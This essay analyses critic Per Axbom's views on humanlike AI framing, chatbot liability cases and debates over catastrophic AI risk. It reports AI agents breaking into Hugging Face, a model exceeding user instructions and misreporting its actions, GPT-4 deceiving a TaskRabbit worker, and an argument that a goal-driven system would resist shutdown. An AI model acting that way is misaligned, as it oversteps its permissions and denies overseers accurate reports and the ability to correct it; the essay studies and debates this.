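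The ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. It added that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site and that its contract terms protected it, but didn't supply the terms. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He found that Air Canada had not taken the reasonable care it owed its customers, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money as a result. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

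Rivers wrote that Air Canada's defence amounted to calling its chatbot a "separate legal entity", an idea he called "remarkable". Press reports often attribute the phrase to the airline. Its actual argument was stranger, because it also denied liability for what human staff tell customers. Employers are generally liable for such statements, so Moffatt would have had a claim even if the chatbot had been a person. A company therefore can't escape liability just because its chatbot seems human. It would have to persuade a court that the chatbot was an outsider.

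According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), two German doctors argued that their company's website chatbot was a third party after it falsely told visitors that the doctors were specialists in aesthetic medicine. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this argument but allowed an appeal. Google argued instead that users were responsible for checking whether what they read was true. The Prindle Institute (2026) reports that this argument also failed in court, and observes that technology companies call their AI responsible or not as it suits them. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) similarly criticises companies that would honour a chatbot's statements only when they want to.

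Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) announced the law. Business groups feared that the bill would also keep out evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, but the final text expressly allows it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledged that the committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this defence.

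The framing has not misled the courts in these cases, but the cases are a poor sample of all disputes because people who sue a company already blame it. Moffatt kept a screenshot and pursued $880 for more than a year. Someone who concludes that the computer went mad, or that they should have known better, would not bring a claim.

Humanlike framing can even help a claimant hold an AI company liable. Tech Policy Press' *AI Companies Should Be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* compares chatbots to people for this purpose, proposing that a provider be liable whenever a human who gave the same advice would be.

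### The suits over self-harm

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. According to AI Standard of Care, her claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of them go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided who was responsible. Garcia's lawyers had presented the chatbot's humanlike design, which Axbom expected to shield the maker, as one of its defects.

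Most of the later suits are against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued the company that August. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calling Raine's death "avoidable". OpenAI denied in court that it had caused the death, citing Raine's "misuse" of ChatGPT and terms that barred minors from using it without a parent's consent. Axbom had written in March 2023 that manufacturers hold the operator responsible in this way. OpenAI's defence is a version of the "just a tool" argument and doesn't depend on the chatbot seeming human.

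Seven more suits followed in November 2025. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) covers another, brought by a mother who blames the chatbot's design. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that the company knowingly released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks (Fischer, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three further suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. These are allegations, and the companies dispute where the fault lies, but the plaintiffs have readily held the companies responsible for their chatbots.

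### How people assign blame

Psychologists have tested Axbom's assumption more directly. Minjoo Joo of Sookmyung Women's University in Seoul reported three studies in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024). Participants read about cases such as software that put racist labels on photographs. For some of them, Joo gave the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. People blamed the AI more when they saw it as having a humanlike mind. They blamed the company less when they had to divide the blame, but not when they rated each party separately.

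Suppose a participant divides 100 points of blame, giving the company 70, the programmers 20 and the AI 10. If a humanlike description raises the AI's share to 30, the company and programmers must lose 20 points between them, even if the participant is just as angry with the company as before. If the participant rated each party on a separate scale, the company could stay at 70. Joo's results therefore support Axbom's claim that blame moves towards the machine, but only partly support his claim that it moves away from the maker.

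In 2014 Adam Waytz and colleagues put 100 people in a driving simulator. Participants blamed a self-driving car less for a crash if it had a name, a gender and a voice, because these humanlike features had made them trust it more. Ziv Epstein and colleagues (2020) studied credit and responsibility for a computer-generated portrait that had sold for $432,500. When they described the software as an agent, participants held the artist who used it less responsible but, contrary to what Axbom would predict, held the technologist who built it more responsible.

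Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found that companies can escape some blame without humanlike framing. In eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did, and less inclined to hold the company responsible, because they didn't think an algorithm could be prejudiced. An employer accused of discrimination might therefore do better to call its software a calculation than to give it a name. This supports the hammer poster's attack on "just a tool" more than it supports the washing machine example.

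### Behaviour that nobody chose

Axbom objects to makers who talk "as if they have no control over what they are making". But their control is limited, as the unplanned flattery in GPT-4o showed. A maker might reasonably say it can't be the author of a sentence it neither wrote nor expected.

The usual reply is that the maker chose to release the product. Under product liability law, manufacturers have long had to pay when a part breaks because of a faulty weld, even though nobody at the factory decided to make the weld faulty. The EU's new product liability directive extends this approach to software, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It also requires courts assessing a defect to consider the product's ability to keep learning after release.

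The reply is strongest when the maker knew about the behaviour. The seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI "knowingly released GPT-4o prematurely, despite internal warnings" that it was manipulative (MLex, *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts*, 2025). If the plaintiffs prove this, it will hardly matter that nobody designed the model to flatter users.

California Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, tests the reply in a case that involved no release. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and traces the attack to OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models without proper oversight. Bonta made Axbom's argument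 almost word for word when he told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

Some press coverage kept describing the AI as acting on its own. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) opens with AI models "going rogue", but later quotes Bonta's objection to that idea. Barmann's news site had headlined an earlier report "OpenAI Says Its Technology Acted on Its Own". OpenAI's spokesman now referred to "misalignment", meaning AI behaviour that its developers did not intend, and said every major AI lab had identified it as a challenge. This wording spreads responsibility across the industry without implying that the AI has a mind.

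The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and also says that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". The two statements are compatible. The owner of a dog that bites can't predict whom it will bite, but can foresee that it will bite someone and keep it on a lead. The court has to assess whether OpenAI knew enough about the danger and took reasonable precautions. In this case, the company's decision to run the tests plays the role that a decision to release would otherwise play.

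Responsibility is harder to assign when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. One company may train it, another may modify it, and a third may put it on a website, where it harms a customer. Under California's statute, none of the three can use the excuse that the AI acted on its own, but the court still has to work out how much of the fault belongs to each.

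## Warnings of catastrophe and the disagreements among hype critics

Axbom counts warnings that AI will wipe out humanity as hype. In his view they exaggerate what the software can do, just as sales claims do, and they help the same companies. His chart *The Elements of AI Ethics* lists them as "fearmongering sentience claims". Axbom ascribes four effects to such claims:

1. They draw attention away from harms that are already happening.
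2. They make people trust the output more, because it seems to come from "all-powerful beings".
3. They help makers shift accountability to the machine.
4. They give more power to the people who issue the warnings, who appear to be the only ones able to save everyone else and so get to tell lawmakers how to regulate.

The chart has a separate element called "It will kill us all!" Axbom labels it "Imagined Harm" and the rest "Real harm that is actually happening". In his caption, he describes the imagined harm as what "bad actors" want regulators and the media to focus on. He writes that no evidence supports it and that spreading the idea is itself harmful. When he released the chart, he argued that people cause all the real harms and can therefore control them.

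The name "sentience claims" is confusing. A sentience claim is a claim or suggestion that an AI system is, or soon will be, conscious or able to feel. But Axbom uses this heading for a future in which AI takes over the world and makes people expendable, which someone could predict without expecting the AI to feel anything. He also gives no evidence that frightening stories make people trust a chatbot's answers. Such stories might have that effect if readers conclude that anything so dangerous must be clever, but they might equally make readers wary.

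### The pause letter

Axbom makes much of the same case in his response to *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for his work on AI.

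In *Why that open letter urging an AI development pause is problematic*, Axbom complains mainly that the institute ignored harm AI already causes: leaked data, biased training material, exploited content moderators, energy use and scams. The complaint is mostly fair. The institute did ask whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth" or automate away all the jobs, but it mentioned nobody whom AI had already hurt. It replied in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was also worried about present harms, and that it had supported the EU's AI Act and the FTC's action on misleading AI claims, which Axbom also supports.

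Axbom's list of present harms includes criminals using AI to invent chemical weapons, and he links to a report that an AI suggested 40,000 candidates in six hours. The institute cites the same experiment as a reason to fear more powerful systems. The researchers never made the compounds, so by the standard of Axbom's chart, this harm also counts as imagined.

He also criticises the institute hosting the letter, which he places in a network of billionaire-driven organisations that promote longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because far more people may live then than now. He says its representatives have put future lives ahead of present ones, and lives in rich countries ahead of lives in poor ones. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* described the Musk Foundation as a major donor to the institute. That is a reason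 to read the letter carefully, but it doesn't refute it, since someone who expects AI to kill everyone within twenty years can object to AI development without caring about the far future.

His complaint about the citations is stronger. The institute wrote that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and the first work cited in its note was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Gebru protested that the paper says almost the opposite, since it counts claims of humanlike intelligence among the main harms of language models. The paper comes first only because the note lists its twelve works alphabetically, and others on the list do argue for catastrophic risk. But the institute still cited the paper to support a premise its authors reject.

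Axbom calls the six-month period a "red herring", because nobody could fix much in that time and it was unclear who would check. The institute answered that regulators could measure the computing power used in training, and that the real work would take longer than six months. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the letter, agreed that a pause would barely slow progress but valued it as practice in cooperation. No lab paused, so the effects of a pause were not tested.

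The institute also wrote that "we" can enjoy an "AI summer". Axbom asks whether people who suffer from biased tools will feel included in that "we" when a small "They" builds the systems. He doesn't quote the institute's statement that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", which is close to his own view. But his objection still stands, because the institute wanted "independent outside experts" to do the auditing and proposed no role for the people AI harms.

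Axbom says the letter is "selling the idea of sentience". The letter doesn't contain the words "sentience" or "consciousness", but it does refer to "digital minds" and "nonhuman minds", so his milder charge that it "insinuates sentience" is defensible. He also overlooks the institute's call for "liability for AI-caused harm", a demand he shares. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors were more generous. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

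Finally, Axbom suspects ethicswashing, an empty show of concern that would let powerful signatories say later that they had tried. Musk's conduct fits this, since he announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023. But *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) reports that the institute counted more than 30,000 signatories a year after the letter, and probably few of them had an AI company to protect.

### Danger without consciousness

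The main reply to Axbom is that an AI system could be dangerous without feeling anything. A chess program takes its opponent's queen because that makes winning more likely, and it doesn't need to enjoy winning. Researchers who fear a catastrophe extend this to more capable systems:

1. Developers train systems to pursue goals over long tasks.
2. Training is imprecise, so a system may pursue something its developers did not intend.
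3. Money, computing power and access help with almost any goal, and being switched off prevents nearly all of them. A system that plans well may therefore gather resources and resist a shutdown.
4. If it plans much better than people do, they may be unable to stop it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom the institute consulted about the letter, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

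Critics of this argument can doubt that AI systems will become so capable, that they will pursue one goal consistently, or that anyone will give them enough access. None of these doubts depends on whether the software has feelings. Axbom's point about human control is more relevant, because someone has to connect a system to bank accounts or laboratories. But he assumes that whoever grants the access can revoke it in time, which is the point in dispute.

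### "No evidence" in 2026

AI has never caused an extinction, so any evidence has to concern the separate steps that would lead to one. Some of the evidence offered in 2023 was overstated. The institute cited a test in which GPT-4 tricked a worker on the errands site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026), OpenAI's published account left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test. The article suggests that such stories are "the best advertising money can't buy". The case fits Axbom's complaint that frightening stories hide the people involved.

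The evidence from 2026 is better. In September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns during internal tests (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). The model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Two months earlier, OpenAI's experimental agents had broken into Hugging Face.

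These events support the claim that training is imprecise. OpenAI, a leading developer with a product to sell, couldn't get the behaviour it wanted by its own deadline. The inaccurate accounts matter too, because people need to know what a system did before they can correct it. But the reported test results don't show that the model tried to gather resources or avoid a shutdown, and OpenAI was able to withhold the model.

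They also don't show how likely extinction is. Suppose one person gives the four steps chances of 90%, 50%, 20% and 10%, each assuming the earlier steps hold. The chance of all four is then 0.9%. Another person gives them 90%, 50%, 80% and 80%, for a total of about 29%. If the news from OpenAI convinces both that training will go wrong, the 50% becomes 100% and their totals double to 1.8% and about 58%. They still disagree about the last two steps, and therefore about how likely extinction is.

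Some of the industry's opponents have accepted part of the warning. Matthew Butterick, a designer and lawyer who helps sue AI companies over their training data, considers a catastrophe from failed alignment much more likely than one from a malignant machine. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) calls it plausible that AI will hack its way out of containment and says this is already happening, though he thinks science-fiction scenarios don't help in making policy. "Unproven" would now be a fairer label for Axbom's chart than "imagined".

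### Who gains from the warnings

Many critics share Axbom's suspicion that fear is good for business. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that the tobacco industry sowed doubt about real dangers, whereas AI companies flood the debate with possible future ones. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the practice "doom trolling" (Newport, *Dear AI Companies*). In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. A commentary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute treats such announcements as a way to "manufacture public trust", which is very close to Axbom's charge of ethicswashing. That September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release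 of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

But not everyone who issues these warnings has a commercial motive. The same month, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Anthropic staff who see the danger as "a clear reality, not hype". They may be sincere, but neither sincerity nor a company's profit from a warning shows whether it is true. Cancelling a product is also a greater sacrifice than signing a letter, so OpenAI's decision is harder to dismiss as publicity.

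Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more than catastrophe throughout. For the public, that counts against Axbom's claim. But he was also thinking of regulators, who have limited time, and the experiments didn't test them.

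### Where the critics part ways

Axbom uses "hype" for promises and threats alike, which hides a disagreement among critics. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts public talk about AI by whether it presents AI as good or bad, how well it assumes AI works and how it expects AI to develop. She distinguishes four narratives: hype, doom, denial and normalcy. Someone who rejects both hype and doom can still adopt the denial narrative.

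Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are the most dismissive of the well-known critics. In *The AI Con* (2025), they call AI "a con" and ask readers to speak of automation instead and name the task being automated. They separate systems that make decisions, classify, recommend, translate, and generate text or images, so that a tool for sorting holiday photographs is not grouped with one for deciding who gets bail. Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR, also distrusts general-purpose systems. In a 2024 paper with the philosopher Émile Torres, she urged researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. Axbom similarly objects to products without a stated purpose, but he expects some tools to be helpful and gives organisations a worksheet for trying them.

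Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects. For instance, AI might find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years, so they want to ask how to speed up the trials safely. The growth in capability since 2024 favours their view over Bender and Hanna's.

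Bender and Hanna want to discard the subject of catastrophe. They describe a US Senate forum in late 2023 where Senator Chuck Schumer asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. They contrast this with the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his daughters because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driving licence to a thief. They are right that such a wide range shows the guests had no agreed way of measuring the risk, but that doesn't justify putting the risk at zero.

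Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, signed the pause letter. In an essay that week, he wrote that he was more worried in the near term about unreliable AI in wide use than about superintelligence. He thought the systems were poor and still wanted to pause work on the next one, a position that Axbom's account of the letter barely allows for.

Kapoor and colleagues want to plan for severe risks, mainly by making society more resilient, since they expect powerful models to be widely available. They also test the claim that AI will soon automate AI research, which underlies many forecasts of explosive progress. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. The team plans to repeat the trials as models improve. Such tests are more useful than Axbom's label because they can show when AI's ability to do this research changes.

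The critics also disagree about how much language matters. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has been a marketing device since the 1950s, when researchers needed a label for a funding proposal. Amber Sinha, an editor at Tech Policy Press, thinks utopian hype and fear of rogue minds both rest on "broken metaphors" that misdirect law and policy. Kapoor and Narayanan propose the phrase "normal technology" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), meaning that people should treat AI like electricity or the internet, not like a separate species. That phrase also has critics, including the education writer Audrey Watters (Watters, 2026, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*).

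### Workers and the limits of "hype"

In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* (2025), Blix and Glimmer attack the whole approach from the left. They argue that calling something hype means saying a tool can't do what its seller promises, but a tool that works badly can still serve the people who use it. For example, when the US government uses AI to scan social media for visas to cancel, wrong matches lead to more deportations and frighten more people into silence.

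They argue similarly that employers can use AI to push down wages even if it doesn't match a worker, as long as it is cheap enough to be a threat. Suppose a client pays a translator $100 for a text worth $150 to the client, a gain of $50. A machine translation is worth only $90 but costs $5, a gain of $85. To offer the same gain, the translator has to cut the price to $65, even though the machine's work is much worse.

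Hype still matters in the same example because it can lower the translator's pay further. If advertising convinces the client that the machine translation is worth $140, the client expects to gain $135 from it, and the translator has to accept $15. Exposing the exaggeration would bring the price back up to $65, though not to $100. Blix and Glimmer grant that correcting false claims is important, but they underrate how much it can help a worker negotiate.

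Their criticism applies less to Axbom than to a critic who only checks sales claims, because his charts include concentrated power and exploited labour. It applies more to his worksheet, because an organisation may count "time saved" as a success when it is the first step towards paying staff less.

### What Axbom borrowed and what he added

On 31 March 2023 Axbom (2023) urged his followers to read the statement that Gebru, Bender and their co-authors wrote about the pause letter. The passage he quoted contains three of the four effects that he later put in his chart. It warns that fantasies of utopia or apocalypse distract people, and that humanlike language lures them into trusting the output and moves responsibility away from the builders. Margaret Mitchell, another co-author of the statement, told Reuters that the letter's narrative "benefits the supporters of FLI", a claim close to the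 fourth effect. Axbom also borrowed from Quintarelli, the FTC and Chowdhury.

Axbom contributes mainly as a designer. Bender and Hanna concentrate on companies' claims, while he pays more attention to their products, including details such as emojis and apologies. A product team can change these details without first agreeing on whether AI will end human life. His charts are also meant for practical use. *The Elements of AI Ethics* sorts 18 harms into six groups so that a team can discuss which to deal with first, and it is easier to use in a meeting than most academic criticism.

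The chart doesn't rank the harms, however, and none of its 18 elements covers an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions and misreports what it did. In 2023 that risk may have seemed to belong with "It will kill us all!", but a company that gives an agent access to its files now has to plan for it.
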